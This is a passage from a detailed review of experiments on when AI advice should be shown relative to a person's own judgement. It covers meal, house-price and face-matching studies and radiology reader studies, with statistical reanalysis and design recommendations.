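Buçinca and colleagues tested the sequential order alongside two other designs meant to make people think. They showed participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. They programmed it to misidentify the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals and suggest replacing the wrong ingredient.

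The 199 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each used two of the designs, with 12 scored meals per design. Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation with the meal, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The other three were cognitive forcing designs: the sequential order, advice on request, and a 30-second wait before the advice.

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results for these three and reported no significant differences between them, so the figures don't show the separate effect of a first answer.

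| | No AI | Advice with the case | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's ingredient removed, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best complete answer, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete answer, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's complete answer accepted, AI wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

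The forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% when people chose which ingredient to remove. Overreliance on the complete answer, which also included the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, but this change was not statistically significant. On the meals the AI got wrong, people using the forcing designs still removed the right ingredient far less often than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people seem to have benefited less from right advice. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right, but its other figures imply that people removed the right ingredient in about 72% of these cases with concurrent advice and 67% with the forcing designs. Accuracy therefore rose 19 points when the advice was wrong but fell about five when it was right. Since the AI was right three times out of four, overall accuracy rose by only about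 a point. For complete answers, a gain of six points on wrong advice was too small to make up for a loss of about five on right advice.

Each mechanism predicts part of this pattern. If people had only become more reluctant to follow the AI, their accuracy when its advice was right would probably have fallen further. They seem to have become somewhat better at choosing which ingredient to remove, but not at the task as a whole.

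According to the abstract, participants gave their least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings show this less clearly. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.91 for concurrent advice and 3.72 for the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than concurrent advice (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult.

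The main support for the trade-off is a correlation between trusting and liking the AI more and doing worse when it was wrong. But people who trust an AI more are likely to follow more of its wrong advice whatever the design, so this doesn't show that reducing overreliance makes a system unpopular.

Buçinca and colleagues also divided the participants by how much they enjoy demanding mental work. In the half who enjoyed it more, overreliance on the choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. They conclude that the forcing designs mostly help people who already like to think hard. That may be true, but a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. On the meals the AI got wrong, the rate of removing the right ingredient rose in both groups, by 21 and 17 points.

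### The same advice in both orders

Introzzi compared the concurrent and sequential orders directly, without mixing in other designs. Participants in Britain estimated the asking prices of 60 homes in London from four photographs and a written description. They did the first 20 alone and the next two sets of 20 with advice from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose AI model from Google. In one set, the advice came with the case, and in the other, it came after the participant's first answer. The design reversed the order of these two sets for half the participants. The thesis's statistics imply that about 40 people took part.

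| | Average error in price | Average distance from the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | £125,411 | £128,771 |
| Concurrent advice | £84,802 | £39,241 |
| Sequential advice | £79,004 | £44,342 |
| AI alone | £66,250 | – |

Introzzi expected concurrent advice to produce more reliance and better estimates. People's final estimates were slightly closer to the AI's with concurrent advice and slightly closer to the true price with sequential advice, but neither difference was significant. In both orders, the advice closed roughly two-thirds of the distance between people's estimates and the AI's.

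Tejeda and colleagues, who used noisy photographs, also found nearly equal accuracy with concurrent and sequential advice. But neither experiment could rule out a difference large enough to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error, calculated from the test statistic in the thesis, runs from about £2,000 in favour of concurrent advice to £14,000 in favour of sequential advice. A £14,000 difference would be important, since the advice as a whole reduced errors by £41,000 to £46,000.

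This experiment also showed no sign of the learning that Green and Chen found. First answers in the sequential set had an average error of £125,117, almost the same as when people worked alone. Pricing London homes may be harder to learn from 20 or 40 examples than scoring loans on a few listed facts.

Introzzi also sorted the participants into five clusters. People in one cluster had an average error of £68,757 with sequential advice and £106,300 with concurrent advice. Because the clusters were based on those same errors, an organisation that wanted to match the order to the person would first have to show that people who did better with one order continued to do so on new cases.

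### Advice on request

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on a task like checking a passport. Participants living in Germany saw pairs of face photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same man. A face-recognition model gave advice that was right for 92.5% of the pairs, and participants knew it could be wrong but not how often. They received no feedback on their answers.

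In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict beside half of their 160 pairs of faces. For the other half, they had to press a key to see it. They did so for 26.5% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy on those pairs did not differ significantly from their accuracy with concurrent advice.

This result reflects small differences in opposite directions. When the AI was right, a typical participant judging a typical pair would be right about 95.6% of the time with concurrent advice and 94.9% with advice on request, according to the paper's statistical model. When the AI was wrong, the figures would be roughly 70% and 77%, though this difference was not significant. If the AI were often wrong, the seven-point gain from giving advice on request would easily outweigh the loss of less than one point when the AI was right. With an AI that is 92.5% accurate, the two roughly cancel out.

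People followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it came with the case. Kokje and colleagues reasonably suggest that people asked when they were unsure. Someone who can't decide whether two faces match has little reason to reject the AI's answer, so asking for advice probably doesn't by itself make people more trusting. Even so, a request button protects against overreliance mainly in the cases where people don't use it, because they never see the wrong advice.

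In the second experiment, with 77 people, the AI's verdict was always on the screen, so the advice was concurrent. The experiment varied access to a similarity score, a percentage showing how alike the AI rated the two faces. Participants saw the score with every pair in one condition and had to ask for it in the other. Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly.

Here people asked for the score when they doubted the AI's verdict, and they then followed the verdict less often than they otherwise did. Their doubts were only weakly related to whether the verdict was wrong. They requested the score in 12.0% of cases when the verdict was right and 19.9% when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, about 88% of the requests still concerned correct verdicts, so people were often doubting good advice. On the pairs where they asked for the score, they did worse than when it was always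 visible.

Explanations on request don't always have this effect. Kokje and colleagues contrast their result with an object-classification experiment by Papenkordt (2024), in which people who asked for an explanation followed the AI more. Those explanations included a written reason, whereas a similarity score is only the AI's verdict expressed as a number. Designers can't assume that people who ask for more information are sceptical, or that they are ready to be convinced.

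### Advice only when the AI disagrees

The third experiment tested conditional advice, a version of the sequential order. Participants answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from their answer. They could then keep their answer or switch. If the verdict matched, they went straight to the next pair. The 86 participants judged 40 pairs this way, 40 with concurrent advice and 40 with no AI.

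Both kinds of advice made people more accurate than they were alone, with no significant difference between the two. With conditional advice, people were right in 93.17% of cases, slightly more than the AI's 92.5%.

The paper reports that overreliance fell from 2.12% of all decisions with concurrent advice to 0.9% with conditional advice. The 0.9% excludes cases where the participant and the AI made the same mistake, which made up another 1.92% of decisions. Because they agreed, no advice appeared, and the participant had no second chance to get the answer right. With these cases included, 2.82% of decisions with conditional advice matched a wrong AI verdict, more than the 2.12% with concurrent advice.

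Converting the percentages into counts makes the comparison easier to follow. Each condition had 86 × 40 = 3,440 decisions:

| | Concurrent advice | Conditional advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong: 258 decisions** | | |
| Accepted wrong advice on the screen | 73 | 31 |
| Made the AI's mistake and saw no advice | – | 66 |
| Right decisions | 185 | 161 |
| **AI right: 3,182 decisions** | | |
| Rejected right advice | 192 | 138 |
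| Right decisions | 2,990 | 3,044 |
| **All right decisions** | 3,175 (92.3%) | 3,205 (93.2%) |

The 73 and the 31 measure different things. The 73 for concurrent advice include people who would have made the AI's mistake anyway, whereas the 31 for conditional advice are all people who had the right answer and gave it up. With conditional advice, people who made the AI's mistake on their own are counted in the next row. Kokje and colleagues note that conditional advice does better on the wrong verdicts once the shared mistakes are excluded, but this removes them only from the conditional column and leaves them in the concurrent one.

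The first answers allow a fairer comparison. In 66 of the 258 cases where the AI was wrong, people made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Seeing the wrong advice added 31 mistakes when advice was conditional. It added only about seven in the concurrent condition, if people there would have made the AI's mistake about as often without advice.

A similar problem affects the finding that people followed conditional advice less. When the AI was right, people accepted the advice they saw in 94% of cases in the concurrent order and 59% in the conditional one. However, the concurrent figure includes all the easy pairs, where people would have agreed with the AI without seeing its verdict, while the conditional figure includes only cases where people had just given the opposite answer.

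To compare like with like, an assessor can apply the formula for the estimated switch fraction from hidden advice, using the first answers in place of the cases where the advice was hidden:

| | Concurrent advice (estimated) | Conditional advice (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice, out of cases where the person would have been wrong | 0.43 | 200/338 = 0.59 |
| Switches to wrong advice, out of cases where the person would have been right | 0.04 | 31/192 = 0.16 |

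In these figures, people switched more often when the advice appeared only when it contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. If people tended to stick to an answer they had already stated, they would have switched less often. The result is also the opposite of the paper's summary, which says that delaying advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. This may be because people pay more attention to a verdict that appears only when the AI disagrees with them than to one that accompanies every pair.

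The estimates for wrong advice are imprecise because the advice was wrong on only three of the 40 pairs in each block, or nine pairs of faces in total. Even if the decisions are treated as independent, the switch fraction, estimated at 0.04, could be anywhere from zero to about 0.14. Another nine pairs might have given a different result, for instance if the faces had been harder to tell apart.

The difference in overall accuracy is uncertain too. Conditional advice produced 30 more correct decisions than concurrent advice, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. Treating the decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 points worse to 2.1 points better.

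Participants also rated their confidence after seeing conditional advice. They were more confident when they correctly rejected the AI's verdict than when they made a mistake, but no more confident when they correctly switched to it. Kokje and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards advice that contradicts one's own judgement. They did not collect ratings with concurrent advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the order caused this difference.

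### Evidence without a recommendation

All these designs eventually give people an answer they can accept without thinking. Le, Miller and colleagues tested an alternative in *Towards the New XAI*. The person picks a possible answer, and the AI lists the evidence for and against it without recommending anything.

Their system calculates the weight of each piece of evidence, which compares how likely it is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false:

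Weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a loan officer thinks that a borrower with a steady job and a recent missed payment will repay. A steady job is twice as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default, so its weight is +1 in base-2 logarithms. A recent missed payment is a quarter as common among those who repay, so its weight is −2. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, their weights add up to −1, which halves the odds of repayment. If four borrowers usually repay for each one who defaults, the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The evidence counts against the officer's hypothesis, but the borrower will still probably repay.

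Le and colleagues compared this approach with giving a recommendation and with giving an explanation but no recommendation. Their approach led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either alternative, although underreliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. This fits the idea that people make better use of an AI when they have to do some of the analysis.

These tests don't show whether evidence alone is better than a first answer followed by a recommendation, because neither alternative to evidence alone used the sequential order. Reliance is also harder to interpret when the AI makes no recommendation, because choosing a hypothesis to examine is not the same as recording a first answer.

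Showing evidence differs less from giving a recommendation when the question is yes/no. Evidence that a borrower will repay is also evidence that the borrower won't default, so a loan officer can often work out what the AI would recommend by checking whether the positive or negative weights are larger. People in a hurry may learn to do this. When there are many possible answers, such as a list of diseases, they would have to ask about several to find the one the AI would recommend.

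### Which design to choose

None of these experiments gives a strong reason to prefer either order for overall accuracy. If an organisation's AI is much more accurate than its staff and all mistakes are about equally serious, the organisation can reasonably show the advice with the case and save the time staff would spend answering first. Kokje and colleagues also favour concurrent advice where the stakes are low and speed matters.

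Asking for a first answer before showing the advice is easier to justify when accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. Buçinca and colleagues' results support asking in that case, although they can't show that a first answer works better than a request button or a 30-second wait. Green and Chen's results give another reason to ask, because staff may learn from comparing their own estimates with the algorithm's. An organisation may also want a record of the first answers.

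A button for requesting advice suits work that people usually get right alone, since they will leave most of the advice unread. It shouldn't be the main safeguard against wrong advice, because people tend to ask when they are least able to judge the answer. The evidence for a compulsory wait is even weaker, because Buçinca and colleagues tested it only as one of three designs whose results they pooled.

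Conditional advice takes less work than the full sequential order. In Kokje and colleagues' experiment, the AI contradicted the participant in only 15% of cases, so people rarely had to answer twice. However, nobody rechecks the mistakes that the person and the AI share. In a workplace, staff would also soon learn that no advice means the AI agrees, and might become surer of a wrong answer. An organisation using this design should have a second person check a random sample of the cases where no advice appeared.

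Comparing the accuracy of the two orders on an organisation's own cases would take more decisions than most of these experiments collected. If people are right about 92% of the time, a trial needs roughly 11,500 decisions in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy, and more if only a few people make the decisions. A smaller trial can still measure how much longer the sequential order takes and how often people switch answers.

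## Choosing the order in medical image reading

Software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images has been available for decades, so radiology has its own names for the orders and some measurements of how long each takes. Researchers in this field usually report sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that the reader detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases that the reader clears) separately, because missing a cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

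### The roles software can take

Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describe three roles:

| Role of the software | What the radiologist does |
|---|---|
| Second reader | Reads the scan unaided, then turns on the software's results and revises the reading |
| Concurrent reader | Reads the scan with the software's results available from the start |
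| First reader | Checks only the software's results |

Second-reader use is the sequential paradigm, provided that the radiologist saves the unaided reading.

According to the guide, most commercial products in early 2023 were validated as second or concurrent readers, and none was licensed as a first reader for clinical work. Researchers have since tested wider roles. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) describes a lung-screening study in which software read the scans first and only 1.9% of participants needed a radiologist's review. In breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and another that used AI to sort examinations by risk. But a product isn't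 licensed for a role just because a trial succeeded, so a hospital still has to check the approved use of any product it buys.

Radiologists may also use a product in a role other than the one it was approved for. Gleeson and colleagues warn that young radiologists on call might use a second-reader product as a first reader and base their reports on its results.

"First reader" has another meaning in breast screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram. There it means the radiologist who reads first, and the second reader still examines the whole image.

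### Reading time and detection in chest CT

Radiologists look for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers, on chest CT scans. Singh and colleagues reviewed seven studies, published between 2010 and 2022, that compared reading these scans with and without software. In the three studies with usable counts, software raised sensitivity by about 14 percentage points. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms found between 0.05 and 1.86 more per scan with software.

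The results for reading time are much less certain:

| | Studies | Average change in time per scan | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 3 | 78 seconds longer | 58 seconds shorter to 213 longer |
| Concurrent reader | 2 | 11 seconds shorter | 499 seconds shorter to 476 longer |

Neither change is statistically significant. A second reader can be expected to add some time, because the radiologist reads the whole scan and then checks every mark. If the true increase is near 78 seconds per scan, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would need another 52 minutes. The interval for concurrent reading is too wide for a department to draw any conclusion from it.

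The review also can't show which order finds more nodules. Sensitivity with software ranged from 38% to 86% in the second-reader studies and from 80% to 84% in the concurrent ones, but the concurrent studies used newer software. Radiologists' unaided sensitivity was 64% to 72% in the concurrent studies but as low as 21% in some second-reader studies. Only two studies, led by Foti and by Hsu, measured reading time in both orders, and the review's pooled analyses compare each order with unaided reading, not with the other order.

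Gleeson and colleagues summarise earlier direct comparisons. In several, radiologists were faster with concurrent reading than with second reading but detected slightly less, though the evidence was limited and the results varied. They may have detected less because marks drew their attention, so they searched the unmarked parts of the scan less closely.

How much a small loss of sensitivity matters depends on what the radiologist misses. In Singh and colleagues' review, software helped most with the smallest nodules, and lung-screening guidelines do not routinely require radiologists to report nodules under 6 mm. If most of the extra missed nodules are that small, a screening service might accept slightly lower sensitivity in exchange for shorter reading times.

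Concurrent advice does not always save time. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found that two readings of a mammogram took 21 seconds on average without AI and 13 seconds with it. They cite another study in which the time rose from 63 to 72 seconds with AI. They stopped timing when the radiologist decided whether to flag the examination, so their own figures exclude the time needed to describe any abnormality.

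### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the orders in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present, for a total of 1,320 decisions per person. They could also tick a box if they would ask a colleague for a second opinion.

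The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight completed their answers for the whole image, clicked a button to reveal the results, and could then revise. The correct answer was the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image earlier. Fogliato and colleagues chose many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

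| | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that the radiologist marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Second opinions wanted on findings marked by the radiologist but not the AI | 11% | 6% |
| The same, for critical findings only | 22% | 9% |

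*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

Agreement is high in both groups because most of the 33 findings were absent from any given image, and both the AI and the radiologists usually left those unmarked. The difference between the groups is clearer for flagged findings.

The 60% threshold offers another way to measure the influence of advice without using first answers. A finding the AI rates at 61% is much like one it rates at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. If radiologists mark findings just above the threshold much more often than those just below it, the flag is probably the reason. In the concurrent group, the rate rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it, while in the sequential group it rose from 25% to 40%. The sequential group changed very few answers after seeing the flags, so some of its rise may have another cause,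 such as a difference between the findings on either side of the threshold. The larger rise in the concurrent group is therefore better evidence that flags shown from the start influenced decisions.

The sequential group's first answers also allow a rough estimate of switching. Its eight radiologists received about 1,160 flags. They had not marked about 450 of the flagged findings themselves, and they added 47 of those after seeing the flag, a switch fraction of about 0.10. If the concurrent group would have marked the same share unaided, the formula for hidden advice gives them a switch fraction of about 0.26. The 0.26 estimate relies on comparing different people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.5. Even so, the radiologists seemed to switch less often when they had answered first, whereas lay participants in the face-matching experiment seemed to switch more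 often.

### Commitment or better judgement

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when the AI was wrong. Better judgement of the advice can't fully explain this, because they also rejected more of its correct advice.

As in the lay experiments, accuracy alone can't distinguish anchoring on the AI from commitment to one's own answers. The sequential group showed evidence of commitment after seeing the advice, changing only 70 of 10,560 answers and adopting the AI's answer in about 5% of initial disagreements. Yet the AI was right about 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the group's final decisions, so it must have been right in many of the disagreements they left unchanged.

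The requests for second opinions support the same explanation. A radiologist who takes a contradiction seriously but still prefers their own answer has a good reason to ask a colleague, and in this experiment asking took one click. When radiologists had marked something the AI had not, those in the sequential group asked about half as often as those in the concurrent group, and they seem to have treated their own answer as final.

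The rates of second opinions are imprecise, with standard errors of three to seven points, and some radiologists never asked for one. "Commitment" might mean either attachment to an answer or reluctance to reopen 33 answers after finishing an image. Fogliato and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing the effort of stopping, reassessing and reaffirming a completed diagnosis. If they are right, a designer could help by showing only the findings where the radiologist and the AI disagree.

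The order mattered least for critical findings, which need immediate care. When the AI flagged one, the concurrent group marked it 67% of the time and the sequential group 65%. For other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Radiologists may examine the image more carefully themselves when a mistake could be fatal.

Answering first didn't make the work noticeably slower. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a substantial difference. The sequential group still felt that the AI sped them up less, rating it 2.5 out of 7 on this, against 4.2 in the concurrent group. They also found its advice useful for fewer images (17% against 36%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

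### Ultrasound and prostate scans

Barinov and colleagues found a similar contrast in a breast-ultrasound study, described in Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?*. Three radiologists reviewed 500 images in both orders. The researchers call concurrent advice "independent", although the radiologist's judgement is less independent in that order. The radiologists' results were significantly closer to those of unaided readings when the advice came after an unaided reading than when it came with the image. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

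Three radiologists are too few to show how radiologists in general behave, and a bigger shift isn't necessarily an improvement. Still, if a company tests its software by showing radiologists the output only after an unaided reading, and a hospital then displays it from the start, the test may understate both the benefit and the harm.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, also had the same radiologists use both orders. Eight radiologists decided from MRI scans whether patients had clinically significant prostate cancer, which biopsies had confirmed or ruled out. In the first round, they diagnosed 75 cases, saw the AI's prediction for each and gave a final decision. At least 30 days later, they judged 100 cases with the prediction shown from the start. Fifty cases appeared in both rounds:

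| On the 50 shared cases | Accuracy | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, unaided | 62.5% | 123 seconds |
| Final decision, sequential | 65.7% | 145 seconds |
| Final decision, concurrent | 64.7% | 116 seconds |
| AI alone | 70.0% | – |

Accuracy hardly differed between the orders. The radiologists took 29 seconds longer with the sequential order, but they had more practice by the time they used the concurrent one.

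In the first round, they disagreed with the AI in 30% of cases and switched to its answer in about a fifth of those. Their accuracy over all 75 cases rose by three points, which implies that about three in four switches were right. When they disagreed and kept their own answer, they were right only 44% of the time, so they would have done better to switch more often. The same was true in the second round, where they were right 35% of the time when they overrode the AI.

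Overall agreement with the AI was 75.5% in the first round and 78.4% in the second. Something other than the order may explain this small rise. Before the second round, each radiologist saw a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's, which may have led them to follow the AI more. Half the cases in the second round were also new, and the AI was right in 69% of the first set and 76% of the second, so its advice may have been easier to agree with in the second.

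### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

A department that shows the AI's results from the start to save time may also be asking its staff to work quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied how time pressure affects the influence of the AI's answer. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with the AI's figure on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second limit.

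The researchers fitted the aided estimates with a weighted sum:

Aided estimate = constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

In this model, if the AI's figure is ten points higher, the expert's aided estimate is 4.4 points higher. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. The researchers conclude that the experts anchored moderately on the AI, and more so when they had to hurry.

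These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because the experts looked at each image again in the second round. An image full of tumour cells would tend to get a high figure from the AI and a high second estimate from the expert, even if the expert never saw the AI's figure. The model could therefore give the AI a positive weight even if the AI had no influence. Time pressure may add to the problem, because hurried estimates are less consistent. The expert's first estimate then predicts the second less well, and the model may shift weight to the AI's figure. A group that estimated twice without AI would show how much of the 0.44 arises in this way.

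The advice seems to have helped on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But estimates can get closer to the truth on average without improving the decisions based on them. These estimates also inform a yes/no decision, because one kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert moved across that threshold to the AI's side, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38.

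Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is these 38 cases divided by all 560 estimates. As in the loan officer's table, the rate would be higher if the denominator included only cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. Some of the 38 may also be ordinary changes of mind by experts who were already near the threshold.

People made 19 of these mistakes in each condition, but their average error was larger under the time limit, at 27.8 points against 19.4. With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants were also never asked for a first answer just before the advice, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would protect people in a hurry.

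### When the second reader sees the first reader's marks

Many breast-screening programmes use two readers so that one can find what the other missed. Ideally they read independently, and other radiologists settle any disagreement. If the second reader sees the first reader's opinion, the second reading becomes a decision with concurrent advice, even without AI.

Sossavi and colleagues tested such a process with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI each marked suspicious areas as first readers. Four other radiologists, the second readers, then saw a first reader's marks as plain boxes and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The researchers randomly varied whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader was told which.

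The second readers' decisions, counted by breast, were closely related to the first readers':

| | Second reader considered the breast suspicious |
|---|---|
| Cancer that the first reader had marked | 303 of 316 (96%) |
| Cancer that the first reader had missed | 20 of 52 (38%) |
| Healthy breast that the first reader had marked | 201 of 394 (51%) |
| Healthy breast that the first reader had left unmarked | 55 of 998 (6%) |

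Influence can explain only part of this. A cancer that one radiologist misses is usually hard for others to see too, so two independent readers would also share many mistakes. To separate influence from difficulty, the researchers would have needed the second readers' unaided judgements, which they did not collect.

The second readers agreed with 92.8% of the human first readings and 80.3% of the AI's. The AI gave them more to disagree with. It found about as many cancers as the human first readers but cleared far fewer healthy breasts:

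| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human first readers alone | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| After a second reader saw their marks | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| After a second reader saw its marks | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The second readers mainly found more cancers when they followed a human first reader, but mainly removed false alarms when they followed the AI. Sensitivity rose by less than two points after the AI, partly because they dismissed 13 cancers it had marked. They dismissed none that a human first reader had marked. Readers who have to reject many false alarms may become too ready to reject the next mark.

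The researchers also compared AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI. They interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinised the AI more closely, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses.

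Telling second readers where the marks came from seemed to help. They corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. These percentages fit 84 and 60 out of 440 readings, so the denominator apparently includes readings where the first reader was right. The abstract attributes the increase to disclosing that the first reader was an AI, but the main text describes comparing all disclosed readings, human and AI, with all concealed ones, so the result supports naming the source whether it is a human or an AI.

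### When both readers see the same AI

Two radiologists who never see each other's opinions can still lose their independence if both see the same AI's advice. As an invented example, suppose each finds 80% of cancers unaided and their misses are unrelated. Together they would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers.

Now both see an AI that flags 80% of cancers. Each radiologist finds 90% of the cancers it flags but only 40% of those it misses, because its clean result reassures them. Each still finds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of cancers overall. But the share that both miss is now:

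0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.08

The pair misses twice as many cancers as before, although neither radiologist has become worse. A study that tests radiologists one at a time would not detect the increase.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested the complete double-reading process. Three breast radiologists shared the reading of mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Each second reader did not see the first reader's opinion, and two of the radiologists discussed every examination that either reader had flagged. They read all the cases without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with its results on the screen.

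With AI, specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. The process found 16 cancers it had missed before, but missed 39 it had found before. Readers made 168 changes from suspicious to clear and six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168, 57 were cancers. If both readers clear an examination, nobody discusses it, so discussion can't catch a mistake the AI has led both readers to make.

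Sensitivity fell partly because the researchers had set the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare and a low rate of false alarms matters more. The radiologists had become very suspicious in a set where half the women had cancer, and the AI's advice made them less so. With a more sensitive setting, they might have missed fewer cancers.

Other studies also suggest that concurrent advice makes readers' assessments more alike. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 with concurrent advice and 0.49 with sequential advice, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Barinov and colleagues' three ultrasound readers also varied less from one another with concurrent advice. A hospital may welcome this consistency, but agreement between two readers is weaker evidence that they are right if both have seen the same advice.

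In Chen and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the eight radiologists was right in 73.3% of cases after sequential advice, four percentage points above the AI. After concurrent advice, the vote was right in 75.0% of cases, one point below the AI. One would expect this if concurrent advice made the radiologists' mistakes more alike, but the two sets of cases differed, and the gap between the vote and the AI was three cases with sequential advice and one with concurrent advice.

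### Which order to use

The second-reader role suits work in which a missed abnormality does serious harm and the department can spare the extra time. To get the full benefit, the department has to deal with radiologists' reluctance to revisit their answers. The software could show only disagreements, and the department could require a written reason or a colleague's opinion when a radiologist overrides the AI on a critical finding. Fogliato and colleagues suggest both requirements to make concurrent advice safer, but these measures address unresolved disagreements in either order.

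A department could also allow radiologists to add findings after seeing the AI but not to remove any. That rule would have prevented the 57 mistaken removals in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, but also the 111 correct removals of false alarms. It makes sense only if the service can follow up the additional suspicious cases.

Concurrent reading is reasonable for high-volume work if the department has confirmed that it saves time with its own scans and software. The department then needs to choose the AI's setting with particular care, because radiologists' sensitivity and specificity may move towards the AI's. When two people read each image, at least one should record a judgement before seeing the AI's results or the other reader's opinion.

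Trainees need regular unaided practice whichever order is used. Singh and colleagues warn that radiologists who depend on AI early in their training may never learn to read scans safely without it.

### A checklist for reader studies

Anyone assessing a study of radiologists and AI can start with these questions:

1. **What did the radiologist record before the AI's results appeared?** Without a saved diagnosis for each case, the study can report agreement with the AI but can't show who switched.
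2. **Did the unaided readings come from the same people and the same cases?** If other people supplied them, differences in skill can look like effects of the AI. If the same people read the cases again weeks later, the study should count changes in both directions or include a group that reads twice without AI.
3. **How many mistakes did the AI make, and of which kind?** In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, it missed 118 cancers but raised only 15 false alarms. If a reader accepted five of those 15, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 15% to 58%. The study can show what happens when the AI misses a cancer, but says little about its false alarms.
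4. **Did the study use the order that the hospital will use?** Results from one order may not apply to the other.
5. **How common was the disease?** Radiologists who meet cancer in every second case become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary screening.

For the first three questions, the studies with enough detail compare as follows:

| | Saved answer just before the AI appeared | Unaided readings for comparison | AI mistakes |
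|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Sequential group only | First answers of the sequential group, same images | About 80 of 1,320 findings |
| Chen and colleagues | First round only | Same radiologists; 50 of the 100 later cases | 23 of 75 cases, then 24 of 100 |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No | Same experts and images, two weeks earlier | Substantial errors on about half of 20 images |
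| Sossavi and colleagues | No | None from the second readers | About 114 of 440 breasts |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | No | Same radiologists and images, six weeks earlier | 133 of 758 examinations |

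## Choosing the order when the adviser is a chatbot

The image classifiers in the radiology studies received only the image, so the radiologist's opinion could not affect their output. A chatbot receives whatever the doctor types. The sequential order still keeps the doctor's first answer independent of the AI's, but if the doctor pastes that answer into the chat before asking for the AI's opinion, it may influence the AI's response.

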